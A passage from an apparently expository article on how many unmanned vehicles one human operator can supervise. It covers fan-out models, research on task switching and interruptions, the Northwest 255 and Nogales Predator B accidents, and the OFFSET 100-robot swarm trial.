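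They concluded that software should guide operators' attention without dictating it, because small changes in the situation can make the model's predictions wrong. The search also relied on the assumption that changing the order of service would not affect how long operators took to choose a robot or deal with it. That may not hold, because someone who suddenly has to help a robot they were not thinking about may need longer to work out what is wrong.

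Operators can also neglect every vehicle for a less important task. In the missile experiment, instructors repeatedly told people that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last. Some people still answered all their messages before dealing with an urgent target. Cummings classified people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. Chatty operators had lower overall scores, but the correlation was modest (−0.292, p = 0.008), and she treated the analysis as exploratory. Poor performers may have fallen behind for some other reason and then turned to chat, the easier task.

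*Dynamic Operator Overload*, a journal article that builds on the work on fan-out, describes software that tracked where operators were looking, predicted when they would fail to stop an aircraft from flying into a hazard, and warned them at those moments. The aircraft took half as much damage as they did without warnings. The warnings were useful, but a simpler alert, such as one for every aircraft approaching a hazard, might have helped as much without eye tracking.

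### Whether autonomy can remove the limit

The 36 percent reduction with automatic firing does not establish the view of Mitchell and colleagues that no amount of autonomy can remove the limit, because a percentage reduction does not set a maximum number of vehicles. It would lower a prediction of 10 vehicles to about 6, and a prediction of 1,000 to 640.

If interaction and wait times stay the same, the formula sets no upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. With 30 seconds of interaction and 45 of waiting, one person could supervise 49 vehicles that worked alone for an hour at a time, or 481 that worked alone for ten hours. By this formula, engineers can keep raising the number of vehicles by making them more autonomous.

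But waiting may not stay at 45 seconds. An operator who has not looked at a vehicle for an hour has more to catch up on than one who looked five minutes ago, and people can also lose awareness because they are bored. Suppose that wait time grows in proportion to neglect time, by 15 seconds for every 100:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (30 + 0.15 × neglect time) + 1

At a neglect time of 300 seconds, the limit is 5, as before. At 3,000 seconds it is 7, but it never reaches 8, however long the vehicles can work alone. If wait time grew more slowly than neglect time, the limit would have no ceiling.

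The argument for an inherent limit therefore needs evidence about how fast waiting grows, which the experiment with four aircraft does not provide.

Replanning is a better reason to expect a limit. However reliable a vehicle is, its neglect time ends when something happens that requires a human decision. In the example with replanning, half of the interruptions came from the vehicle and half from new orders. If the vehicle itself never caused an interruption, neglect time would return to 300 seconds, and the limit would rise only from 3 to 5 vehicles. Raising it further would require fewer new orders, quicker decisions, software that makes some of the decisions, or decisions that each cover several vehicles.

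The number of vehicles is therefore a poor measure of the limit. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each decision and is busy 70 percent of the time can make 84 decisions an hour. That could cover 84 missiles that need one decision each, seven drones that need 12 each, or a much larger swarm in which one order moves dozens of robots, as in the later field trial with 100 robots.

People can probably make only so many careful decisions in an hour, but the case that this sets a fixed limit on how many vehicles one operator can supervise is much weaker.

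## What switching between tasks costs

A replan takes up an operator's attention beyond the seconds spent comparing schedules. An operator who turns from camera imagery to a replan prompt has to switch from the rules for judging imagery to those for judging a schedule, then return to the imagery and resume where they left off. They also have to remember anything they have put off, such as a question from headquarters.

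Psychologists have studied these steps mostly one at a time, with students doing simple tasks on a screen. Some of the delays they found last a fraction of a second, whereas operators of unmanned vehicles can lose minutes. The laboratory results therefore explain the problem only if at least one step can cause a long delay or a forgotten action.

### Dropping one set of rules and loading another

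The best-known experiments on switching between tasks are in Rogers and Monsell's *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995). People saw a letter and a digit side by side, such as G7, and classified either the digit as even or odd or the letter as a consonant or a vowel. The task changed every second trial in the first five experiments and every fourth trial in the last. The characters moved clockwise around the screen, and their position showed which task to do.

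People were slower on the first trial after a change of task than when they repeated a task. Psychologists call this difference the switch cost. Rogers and Monsell varied the pause between a response and the next pair of characters. The difference shrank as the pause grew to 0.6 seconds, so people could do part of the switch in advance. But a large difference remained even with a pause of 1.2 seconds, though only on the first trial of the new task.

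Rogers and Monsell's explanation is that part of the switch cannot begin until the new material appears. Someone can get ready to judge letters, but can't finish getting ready until they see one. If the same is true of operators, one who hears a replan prompt can prepare to judge a schedule but will still be slow at first when the display opens.

Dreisbach, Goschke and Haider (2007) note that the difference could arise because repeating a task speeds people up, rather than because changing tasks slows them down. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, who loses time by alternating in either case.

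People also work more slowly when they might have to switch tasks, even if they don't switch. LaPlume (2022) describes this as the mixing cost. In a session that mixes two tasks, people take longer on trials that repeat the previous task than they do in a session with only one task. The usual explanation is that they have to keep both tasks in mind and stay ready for a change. Mixing costs tend to be larger than switch costs. An operator who might get a replan prompt at any moment could therefore work more slowly on the imagery even if no prompt arrives, and utilization would not show why.

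### How a suspended goal fades

An operator who puts the imagery aside also has to remember what they were trying to do with it. Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued that goals fade like other memories. In many early models of thinking, however, goals were easy to remember. *Interrupting Problem Solving* explains that in ACT-R, a widely used computer model of the mind, a person could suspend a goal and later recall it instantly and without error.

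In ACT-R, the strength of a memory is called its activation. The usual equation for it, leaving out the effect of cues, is:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …)

Each t is the number of seconds since one of the times the person thought about the goal. Suppose an operator last thought about checking a boat's fuel 64 seconds ago and about the new schedule one second ago. The sum inside the brackets is 0.125 for the fuel and 1 for the schedule, so the schedule has a large advantage. If the operator had also briefly remembered the fuel four seconds ago, its sum would be 0.625.

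The sum for a single thought halves each time its age quadruples, so a goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Altmann and Trafton add that traces of old goals compete with the current one, and that a new goal needs a moment of attention to become stronger than its competitors. They also argue that once a suspended goal has become weaker than the others, a person needs a cue to bring it back, such as the sight of the boat on the map.

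Fading is useful in this account because it stops old goals from competing with the current one. But an operator who gives a replan enough attention to do it well also weakens the goal they left.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model against the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between pegs and have to postpone some moves while they make others. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) then interrupted people in the middle of similar puzzles. People took extra time to recall their goal, and the delay was greater when the interruption was longer or more complex. The length of the interruption alone therefore doesn't explain the delay, and Hodgetts and Jones argue that ordinary switch costs don't either.

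A short warning before an interruption helps. Trafton and colleagues (2003) alerted some people eight seconds before an interruption and made others switch at once. The people with a warning prepared more, judging by what they said aloud, and resumed the original task faster. Those without one improved with practice, so interruptions may disrupt experienced operators less than they disrupted the beginners in most of these experiments.

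A replan prompt can act as this kind of warning. In OPS-USERS, the operator chose when to open the schedule display and could first finish with an image or make a mental note of where to resume. A veto with a countdown gives the operator less freedom to do this.

### Losing one's place after three seconds

Even very short interruptions can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven steps whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. Each step required a choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. For example, at U students said whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether it was red or yellow. The rules were on a sheet beside the computer, but nothing showed which step came next.

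About once every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box and then continue where they had left off. Two hundred of them typed four characters each time, and the other hundred typed two.

| | Four characters | Two characters |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the interruption | 4.4 s | 2.8 s |
| Wrong step immediately afterwards | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong step later on | 1.8% | 2.0% |

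After the longer interruptions, correct responses took 3.04 seconds, compared with 2.73 seconds later on. The shorter interruptions did not slow people significantly. Measuring only time would have shown a loss of 0.3 seconds at most and missed a doubling or tripling of the error rate.

After the interruption, students who chose the right step carried it out as accurately as usual. The interruption therefore made them lose their place but did not make them worse at the work. They had recovered by the second step.

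Fading does not fully explain these results, because the shorter interruptions lasted about as long as one ordinary step and so gave a student's memory of their place little extra time to fade. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to something keeps related memories active, and that an interruption removes this support by drawing attention away. If they are right, even a short replan can make an operator lose their place.

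A small error rate can add up over many interruptions. An operator who answers a replan prompt every 30 seconds returns to other work 20 times in ten minutes. If each return carried the 5.8 percent risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one wrong step would be:

1 − 0.942²⁰ = 70%

At the ordinary rate of 1.8 percent, the chance would be 30 percent. Real operators' work differs from this task in at least two important ways, so these figures are not predictions for them.

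One difference is that an operator can often see where they left off. Altmann and colleagues note that most earlier experiments had found long delays after interruptions but no extra errors, and suggest that richer displays let people take time to reconstruct what they were doing. A map that shows each vehicle's route and completed tasks might likewise let an operator avoid an error by taking longer to resume. The map helps less with anything the operator has only in memory, such as a suspicion that a truck in the last image was hostile.

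The consequences of a wrong step also differ. After an interruption, students tended to repeat the step they had just done more often than they skipped the next one, although this difference was clear only with the longer interruptions. Repeating a command to a drone may do no harm, but skipping one can be serious, as it was in accidents where people omitted an action while dealing with something else. The experiment is strong evidence that interruptions make people lose their place, but weaker evidence that they make people skip steps, which is the more dangerous error.

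Altmann and colleagues mention that people often forget a step that remains after they have achieved their main purpose. An operator might send a drone on a new route and then forget to cancel the search task planned for the old one. Replanning creates many such steps, and they are easy to forget because the urgent part feels finished as soon as the vehicle turns.

### Remembering what was put off

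Prospective memory is remembering to do something later without being reminded. An operator uses it when they plan to lower a drone's camera after the drone crosses a river and must remember to do so while doing other work.

Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, applied Altmann and Trafton's account to this problem. In their model, something the person sees can reactivate the intention, so the operator who sees the drone reach the far bank may remember the camera. An intention tied to a time, such as checking the boat's fuel in five minutes, has no such cue unless the operator looks at a clock or sets an alarm.

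A replan can separate the intention from its cue. Suppose that an operator has put off three actions when a new schedule swaps the routes of drones A and B and cancels an inspection:

| Action put off | Original cue | After the replan |
|---|---|---|
| Lower drone A's camera | A crosses the river | Lower B's camera instead when B crosses |
| Ask for a second look at a bridge | A finishes its inspection | No longer due |
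| Send the boat north | The boat has refueled | Still due |

After approving one new schedule, the operator has to reconsider three intentions. They must keep the one about the boat, drop the one about the bridge, and move the one about the camera from drone A to drone B. If they don't update the camera intention, seeing A will remind them of an action that is no longer needed, and seeing B may not remind them of anything.

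Each further revision repeats this work, and the operator does not immediately forget the old versions. An operator who has changed the camera plan three times may remember several versions and be unsure which is current. By Altmann and Trafton's account, the operator must give the latest version enough attention to make it stronger in memory than the others, but the next replan prompt may interrupt this.

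The strikes on cancelled targets in the experiment with four aircraft are the kind of error an outdated intention would produce, but an operator who never read the cancellation would make the same mistake. Trafton and Harrison's model can't show which explanation is right, because they fitted it to a classic laboratory experiment in which people had to remember an instruction that stayed the same. The argument that revisions make remembering harder is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it needs a test in which the deferred actions change.

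Software could take over much of this burden. If operators attached each deferred action to an entry in the schedule, the automated planner could move or delete the action along with its task. But operators would have to enter the action first, and people often rely on memory because an action seems too small to write down.

### From fractions of a second to minutes

Switching between the rules of different tasks takes too little time to explain the long delays. If each switch takes an extra 0.3 seconds, an operator who answers 20 prompts in ten minutes, switching to the schedule and back each time, makes 40 switches and loses 12 seconds, or 2 percent of that time. In the experiment with four aircraft, waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds per session. Losing that much time to switching would take 880 switches, or about one every two seconds for half an hour.

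The effect on fan-out is equally small. In the earlier example with 300 seconds of neglect time and 30 seconds of interaction, adding 0.3 seconds to each interaction lowers the limit from 11 vehicles to 10.9. If operators needed ten extra seconds to regain their understanding of each vehicle's situation, the limit would fall to 8.5.

An operator could plausibly need that long to pick a task back up, because they have to find the vehicle, recall its purpose, check what has changed and decide what to do. The more the situation has changed, the longer this takes. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of interaction wait time. In the four-aircraft experiment, interaction waits were much shorter than the waits caused by lost awareness.

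A forgotten action can cause a far longer delay, because the delay lasts until something reminds the operator. If an operator means to return to a circling aircraft in 20 seconds but forgets, the aircraft may circle for minutes. How long it circles depends little on the time the operator saved or lost on the replan.

Operators can neglect a vehicle because they never noticed that it needed help, not just because they forgot. This is more likely when they return from another screen, because people often miss changes that happen while something briefly blocks their view, an effect psychologists call change blindness. An operator may then resume quickly and confidently with an outdated picture of the mission, which would look like a success if judged by resumption time.

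Of these mechanisms, therefore, only forgetting and failing to notice could easily cause delays of several minutes. The waits caused by lost awareness probably include both, but the four-aircraft experiment cannot separate them, because an operator who has forgotten an aircraft behaves much like one who never noticed the problem.

### What happens with robots

In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervising four or eight robots were faster when they repeated an action than when they chose a different one. Switching took longer when the robots were more automated, perhaps because the supervisors knew less about what the robots had been doing. The number of robots did not affect how much time switching added. Other work on supervising robots through video found that switching can carry a large penalty and that its size depends on the task, so a designer cannot apply one figure to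 every job.

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They either steered it continuously or gave it a series of waypoints. When the robot got stuck, people using waypoints left it standing longer than those who steered, because they could become absorbed in the arithmetic. The main problem was noticing that the robot had stopped, and the difference disappeared when an alarm and a flashing icon signalled this.

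The alarm signaled when to change from arithmetic to navigation, but it did not make the change any easier. This fits the view that reminders can save more time than faster switching. However, the delays in the experiment were short, and people had only one robot to think about.

People also find ways to avoid demanding switches. In another experiment in the same paper, 23 people directed teams of three robots toward goals in a complicated environment. The researchers expected them to attend to the robots in turn, but those with at least two hand-steered robots did better than predicted. They had spread the robots out and guided whichever one was near a goal, ignoring distant goals. An estimate that assumes a fixed number of switches may therefore overstate the difficulty for operators who are free to reorganize their work.

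Taking away operators' freedom to choose their next task can cancel the benefit of good advice. Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014), in *Task switching and single vs. multiple alarms for supervisory control*, found that people did worse than predicted when software directed them to a particular robot. In a further analysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, they report that people gained nothing from guidance that followed a demonstrably better order. They suspect that switching is harder when someone else chooses the next task. This supports Crandall and colleagues' earlier conclusion that software should guide operators' attention without dictating it. It also means that the best time for a planner to replan may be a bad time for the operator.

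The strongest evidence that switching tasks does little harm comes from *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023). Thirty-nine people watched video from either four or nine robots and reported any that stopped, circled on the spot or kept turning from side to side. In some two-minute sessions, a notification interrupted them, and they had to answer questions about a faulty robot or type a short message.

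The interruptions had no significant effect on the share of faults people reported (p = 0.81) or on how quickly they reported them (p = 0.95). The number of robots had a large effect on both. But people found the interrupted sessions more demanding, especially when they had to type messages unrelated to the robots.

This result shows that interruptions do not always harm supervision, but it leaves out the delays that matter most here. If a robot failed while a participant was typing, the researchers started timing only when the participant returned, so the robot's wait during the interruption did not count. The task also required little memory, because returning participants could see from the videos which robots were in trouble without recalling a plan or a deferred action. Under Altmann and Trafton's account, interruptions should do little harm in those conditions.

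Air traffic control makes greater demands on memory. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, found that an interruption lowered situation awareness among 44 new graduates preparing for the job. In a second experiment with 80 graduates, the effect depended on whether the main task was visual or auditory. The participants had little experience, and a drop in awareness is not the same as a missed action, but these experiments are closer to an operator's work than tests of switching between letters and digits.

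*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes an experiment with simulated drones that tested whether cues could help. The researchers asked 25 students, most of them in military training, to protect a convoy with three semi-autonomous drones. Twice in each session, the researchers took the students away to do a planning or map-reading task. The students returned when the convoy reached a set point and they had to decide, for example, whether to stop it before a threat zone or send it along a route the drones had already cleared.

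In one of the participants' two sessions, an eye tracker checked whether they had looked at important changes. If they had not looked at a change after three seconds, the software displayed a message, a change of color or a flashing box. Participants performed significantly better with these cues, although 88 percent said afterwards that they had not noticed them.

The improvement fits the idea that operators need help finding what has changed. But everyone was interrupted in both sessions, so the comparison does not show how much harm the interruptions did. The cues were also active throughout the mission, so some of the benefit may have come from helping people notice changes they would otherwise have missed while at the screens. Few studies of unmanned vehicles have measured how many seconds operators take to resume after a replan, or how many deferred actions they forget. There is good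 evidence that replanning makes operators lose their place, but only indirect evidence so far that this accounts for most of the time their vehicles spend waiting.

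## Two accidents in which interleaved tasks hid a missed step

In two aviation accidents, a missed step led to the loss of an aircraft, whereas in most laboratory studies of interruptions it only leads a student to a wrong answer. The people involved in both accidents were interleaving tasks, or moving back and forth between unfinished ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both and could establish what people had done with much more confidence than why they had done it.

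### Northwest Airlines Flight 255

On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 took off from Detroit for Phoenix with its flaps and slats retracted. Pilots extend these panels from the rear and front edges of the wings to get enough lift at low speed. Without the extra lift, the aircraft barely climbed. It hit a light pole 14 seconds after liftoff and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground.

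The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) reconstructs the taxi from the voice and data recorders. The wind had shifted, and controllers finished reversing the direction of runway traffic four minutes before the flight left its gate. The crew had takeoff figures for the old direction but now had to use runway 3 Center, the shortest available.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:34:50 | The controller clears the aircraft to taxi and tells the crew to expect runway 3 Center |
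| 8:35:43 | The controller gives a route and a new radio frequency. The first officer repeats the route but does not change frequency |
| 8:35:55 | The first officer tells the captain he is getting the new recorded airport information |
| 8:36:37 | Someone in the cockpit mentions the takeoff speeds, and the captain then mentions the trim setting |
| 8:37:08 | The captain asks whether they can use runway 3 Center, and the first officer goes to check the weight limit |
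| 8:38:01 | The first officer reports that they have missed their turn, and the controller gives a new route |
| 8:39:35 | The pilots have agreed that the aircraft is light enough |
| 8:42:11 | The controller sends them onto the runway to wait |
| 8:44:04 | The controller clears them for takeoff |

The aircraft weighed about 2,000 pounds less than the limit for the new runway with the flaps at 11 degrees, the setting the crew planned to use. So although the runway change required replanning, most of the plan still held. The pilots still had to extend the flaps, but they were checking the plan when they would normally have extended them.

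The airline allowed the first officer to extend the flaps without telling the captain once the aircraft was clear of the parking area. The captain then had to call for the taxi checklist, and the first officer had to ask about it if the captain didn't. The first item required both pilots to confirm the flap setting aloud. Neither pilot mentioned the checklist or moved the flap handle. The NTSB named the failure to use the checklist as the probable cause.

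Investigators could not determine why the first officer did not extend the flaps. He may have been distracted by the airport information and the weight calculation, or he may have waited on purpose in case the new runway required a different setting. By the time he had finished those tasks, the aircraft was well past the place where he usually extended the flaps. The NTSB believed that both pilots thought they had already completed the checklist, but neither survived to confirm this.

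A takeoff warning should have sounded when the captain advanced the throttles, but the warning system had no power because no current was getting through a circuit breaker behind his seat. The NTSB could not tell whether someone had opened the breaker, it had tripped, or it had looked closed without conducting. The system's fault light came on only for faults inside the unit, not for a loss of power to it.

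### The Predator B near Nogales

On April 25, 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the Mexican border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. Nobody was hurt, but the nearest house was within 300 feet of the wreck, according to FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs*.

The pilot flew the aircraft from one of two almost identical consoles at an Army airfield, while a Border Patrol agent controlled the camera from the other. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) explains that one lever had a different job on each:

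| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the iris |
| Middle | Fuel off | Locks the iris |
| Back | Fuel off, propeller blades edge-on to the air | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If the pilot moved control of the aircraft to the camera console without touching the lever, the engine would stop.

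The pilot began his second shift of the night at 3 a.m. Later, a screen on his console went blank and came back with frozen data. He decided to fly from the other console, and the agent left the room to make way for him. The pilot also called his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp, on his cell phone. A technician moved between his own workstation and the front of the control station, recording what had gone wrong and telling the pilot to switch consoles.

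The emergency checklist for the switch had five items. The pilot said he had checked the first two, the ignition and the stabilization system. The third was the fuel lever. He told investigators that he was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and failed to match the controls on the two consoles.

Control moved to the second console at 3:32:57, and the engine lost its fuel. Four seconds later, the screen displayed an engine failure. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He and the technician decided to cut the radio link, because the aircraft's software would then make it climb and fly a preset course until someone regained contact.

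That would have been a reasonable response to a faulty console. But the aircraft could not climb with its engine stopped, and cutting the link left the pilot unable to turn the fuel back on. The instructor arrived shortly afterwards and said that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft had descended out of radio range and shut down its backup satellite link to save battery power. It hit the ground about 17 minutes after the switch.

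This accident involved an interrupted transfer of control, not a mission replan. Nobody had changed the aircraft's orders, and the pilot was not comparing plans. It is relevant to replanning only because someone dealing with an unexpected problem left a control set for its previous use.

Gaps in the pilot's training may also explain the error. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which had no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. His records showed no specific training in switching consoles, and he had not completed the training on handing over control. Customs and Border Protection had allowed him to fly only with an instructor in the control station. The NTSB included the instructor's absence in the probable cause, along with the failure to use the checklist. It also cited poor maintenance procedures, weak oversight of the program and repeated console lock-ups that nobody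 had resolved. The log listed 16 since the previous December.

### How a routine loses a step

Airline pilots deal with interruptions on ordinary flights too. In their 2009 book *The Multitasking Myth*, Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi compared airline manuals with what they had observed from the spare seat in the cockpit. The manuals described a flight as a predictable sequence of tasks under the crew's control. In practice, controllers and cabin crew interrupted the pilots, information arrived late, and the pilots had to postpone or reorder steps.

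Crews usually managed this well, but their skill depends partly on habit. In a familiar routine, finishing one step reminds the pilot to do the next. A pilot who postpones a step loses that reminder and has to rely on prospective memory. An experienced pilot may also remember extending the flaps on hundreds of earlier flights, which makes it easy to assume he has done it on this one.

This explanation fits Flight 255 well. The first officer's usual cue was the start of the taxi, when he was busy with the radio and then the weight limit. The pilots also mentioned the trim and the takeoff speeds, the second and third items on the taxi checklist, without dealing with the first. Dealing with later items could have made the whole checklist feel finished.

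The design of the checklists made this more likely. The NTSB pointed out that the other checklists before takeoff each had a clear trigger, such as the last engine starting or the aircraft reaching the runway. Pilots could do the taxi checklist at any time during the taxi, so no single event reminded them of it.

The explanation fits Nogales less well. The pilot had 27 hours on the aircraft and no recorded training in switching consoles, so he probably had no firm routine for an interruption to break. He may have known to match the levers and forgotten under pressure, or he may never have learned the step well enough to remember it. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Range Of Safety Issues In UAV Investigation* reports a finding that he was not proficient in emergency procedures, which supports the second possibility.

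### Small drones at two disasters

Less dramatic errors show how settings from an old task can carry over into a new one. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, the roboticist Robin Murphy describes two deployments of small drones in 2018, one to the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii and one to Florida after Hurricane Michael. She distinguishes novelty, such as a new sensor or mission, from the strain of an emergency, which can make people err even on a routine mission.

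At Kilauea, the team made 44 flights, sometimes wearing respirators and working near deafening explosions. One squad had to fly a routine mapping mission three times because the drone had not recorded its pictures correctly on the first two flights. Murphy presumes someone made a mistake setting up the software or transferring the data. The next day, another drone hovered instead of climbing to its planned height. The pilot eventually found an altitude limit left over from a flight in the continental United States, and the drone worked once he reset it.

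In Florida, the team made 80 flights on a more predictable schedule. Several squads mislabeled data, which the data manager later corrected. In a more serious error, one squad mapped an area that overlapped a neighboring squad's, and two drones flew there at the same time and height. One squad noticed and changed altitude, but it was unclear whether the other ever knew.

Murphy's cases don't fit well with her summary, in which errors were minor on standard missions after the hurricane and more notable on novel missions at the volcano. The near collision happened in Florida after the hurricane, and the failed mapping flights at Kilauea were on a routine mission. She concludes that the physical and mental effects of an emergency may be the main source of error, because she thought only lack of sleep had changed before the failed mapping flights and the altitude problem.

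Fatigue is a plausible cause, but a rested pilot can also overlook a setting left over from another site. There were so few errors, some with only presumed causes, that we cannot tell from these deployments whether fatigue, unfamiliar work or ordinary forgetting was responsible. The deployments also provide little evidence about replanning, because most squads had one pilot flying one drone at a time and Murphy did not record what the pilots were doing just before each error.

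### Whether interruptions caused the omissions

In both accidents, the order of events makes an interruption a plausible cause. But accident reports cannot show how often interruptions lead to missed steps, because investigators do not count the crews who had a late runway change, looked up the new figures and still extended the flaps.

Interruptions are also so common that investigators would find one before most accidents even if interruptions did no harm. If crews were interrupted while taxiing on nine flights in ten, about nine in ten accidents caused by a forgotten step would follow an interruption by chance alone. To show that interruptions matter, researchers would have to find that crews miss steps more often when they are interrupted.

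The pilots' carelessness with checklists was another cause of the Flight 255 accident, and it began at the gate, before the runway change could have distracted anyone. The captain did not call for the checklist after the engines started, and the first officer read it without announcing that it was complete. The NTSB also criticized the captain for starting three conversations unrelated to the flight. It considered the distractions during the taxi ordinary for such an experienced crew, and thought they led to an omission because the crew was not following standard procedures.

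This is the most convincing account of the accident because neither loose procedures nor interruptions explain it alone. The pilots' relaxed manner suggested to the NTSB that they had long worked without strict procedures, so that habit alone does not explain why they missed this step on this flight. A proper checklist would probably have revealed the mistake despite the interruptions. But investigators had only one flight to examine, so they could not work out how much each cause contributed.

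Interruption is a less convincing explanation for the Nogales crash. Better training, an instructor in the room or a reliable console might each have prevented it. The pilot was dealing with several things at once, but the report does not establish whether the phone call came between the second and third checklist items.

A simulator experiment could provide the missing comparison. Researchers could give a random half of the crews a late runway change and count missed steps in both groups, including those the crews caught themselves. Serious omissions are rare among trained pilots, so the experiment would need to include many crews or count smaller mistakes.

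Murphy writes that human error accounts for more than half of the failures when people use robots in disasters and similar events. That figure has the same limitation. It describes the causes of failures, not how often operators make mistakes or how many they correct in time.

### Barriers that catch a missed step

At the NTSB's hearing on Flight 255, a professor from the University of Miami listed six defenses against human error. The table applies his list to both accidents.

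| Defense | Flight 255 | Nogales |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own care, supported by procedures | Nobody called for the taxi checklist | The pilot did not use the checklist |
| A colleague | The captain did not check the flaps | The instructor was in another building |
| Instruments | The flap and slat indicators were outside or at the edge of the area pilots watch during takeoff | The screen showed an engine failure, but the pilot did not work out why the aircraft was descending |
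| Warnings | The takeoff warning had no power | Every fault set off the same tone, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite link |
| People outside | Two pilots in other aircraft later said the flaps had been extended | Controllers expected the aircraft to fly its usual lost-link course |
| Machines that act by themselves | The automatic slat extension and the system that pushes the nose down in a stall do not work with the slats retracted | The engine could not restart with the lever in the fuel-off position |

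The last row shows a weakness in both designs. Missing the step also disabled the automatic protection that was supposed to guard against missing it.

Barriers can also fail together because they depend on the same person's memory. Suppose that a crew forgets the flaps on one flight in 1,000, misses the checklist on one in 100, and has a dead takeoff warning on one in 1,000. If these failures were independent, all three would coincide on:

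1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = one flight in 100 million

But suppose that whatever makes the crew forget the flaps always makes them forget the checklist too. The checklist then adds no protection, and the risk is one in a million, 100 times what it would be if the two lapses were independent. These rates are invented, but this kind of dependence is plausible for Flight 255, because the pilots normally extended the flaps and did the checklist within the same few minutes.

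From May 1985, the airline had listed the flaps on both the taxi checklist and the one just before takeoff. It meant the overlap to be temporary while it moved the item to the earlier checklist, partly to reduce the crew's work just before takeoff. In December 1986, eight months before the accident, it removed the flaps from the later checklist. The pilots of Flight 255 went through the items on that checklist, although not quite as the airline required. If the flaps had still been on it, the pilots would have had a good chance of finding the mistake while they waited on the runway.

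A warning does not depend on anyone's memory, but someone has to know that it works. The airline required crews to test the takeoff warning when they took over an aircraft, but not before every flight. After the accident, the manufacturer recommended a test before each departure. The NTSB also wanted the fault light to come on when the warning system lost power. The Federal Aviation Administration had treated the warning as non-essential during certification because pilots had other ways of checking the aircraft. That reasoning is weak because crews need the warning most when they have failed to make those checks.

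An interlock goes further than a warning by blocking an action until a condition is met. The crew of Flight 255 missed two steps on the taxi checklist. Missing one of them, which had no interlock, was fatal. The other step, setting the thrust computer for takeoff, had an interlock, because the automatic throttle would not stay on until the computer was set. The pilots noticed the problem as soon as they tried to use the throttle, found the cause and fixed it in about 15 seconds.

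The altitude limit at Kilauea had a similar effect. It kept the drone hovering, so the pilot could see that something was wrong while the drone was still under control. An error is much easier to recover from if it stops the work before anything irreversible happens.

The NTSB calculated that, despite the flap error, the aircraft would have cleared the light pole by about 350 feet if the captain had recognized the stall within three seconds of the first warning and followed the standard recovery, which included extending the flaps to 15 degrees. But the pilots probably thought they had flown into a sudden change in the wind, which controllers had been warning about, and the procedure for that does not involve changing the flaps.

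At Nogales, software could have blocked the transfer of control until the levers on the two consoles matched. But that interlock might be dangerous if the first console had failed completely and the aircraft needed commands at once. A safer design would keep the engine running during a transfer and shut off the fuel only after a separate, deliberate command. The pilot could then correct the lever without losing the aircraft.

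Software for supervising several vehicles could use the same approach after a replan. It could require confirmation before a vehicle's old settings carry over to a new task. It could also block strikes on targets that headquarters had cancelled, which would have prevented the wrongful strikes in the four-aircraft simulation. This works only for conditions that the designers have foreseen and the software can check. It would not catch an operator forgetting to take a planned second look at a suspicious truck, unless the operator had entered that plan into the system.

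## One commander and 100 robots

In November 2021, one person at a time directed a swarm of drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. This was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA program on robot swarms in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, was above the overload threshold only about 3 percent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment in which some people lost track of four aircraft.

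### The robots and the mission

The CCAST team, led by Raytheon BBN, built the swarm from small commercial robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. Printed tags around the town stood for clues, explosives, hostile people and a high-value target. The robots read the tags with their cameras. Some tags could "neutralize" a robot over Bluetooth, which took it out of the mission until a medic revived it. In a typical mission, the swarm searched the town for information on where the high-value target was, then found and secured it.

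The team completed 20 shifts lasting 1 to 3.5 hours each, and Adams and colleagues collected workload data in 12 of them. Four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room because of rain, and in these the commander directed only simulated robots. Most of the other shifts mixed real and simulated robots, which the commander controlled in the same way.

Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years, and used its interface for three to eight hours a week.

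### Commanding the swarm by plays

The commander could not see the real robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan and could test it in simulation. The commander started each part of the plan by pressing a virtual button. For anything outside the plan, the commander called a play (the team's word was "tactic"), such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander could pick the robots for a play or let software choose suitable ones nearby.

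The robots planned their own routes and tried to get around one another when blocked. A drone with a low battery could call for a replacement. Software therefore did much of the tactical replanning. The commander responded to new information mainly by adding plays, because the interface offered no real way to restructure the prepared plan during a mission.

### Estimating workload from sensors

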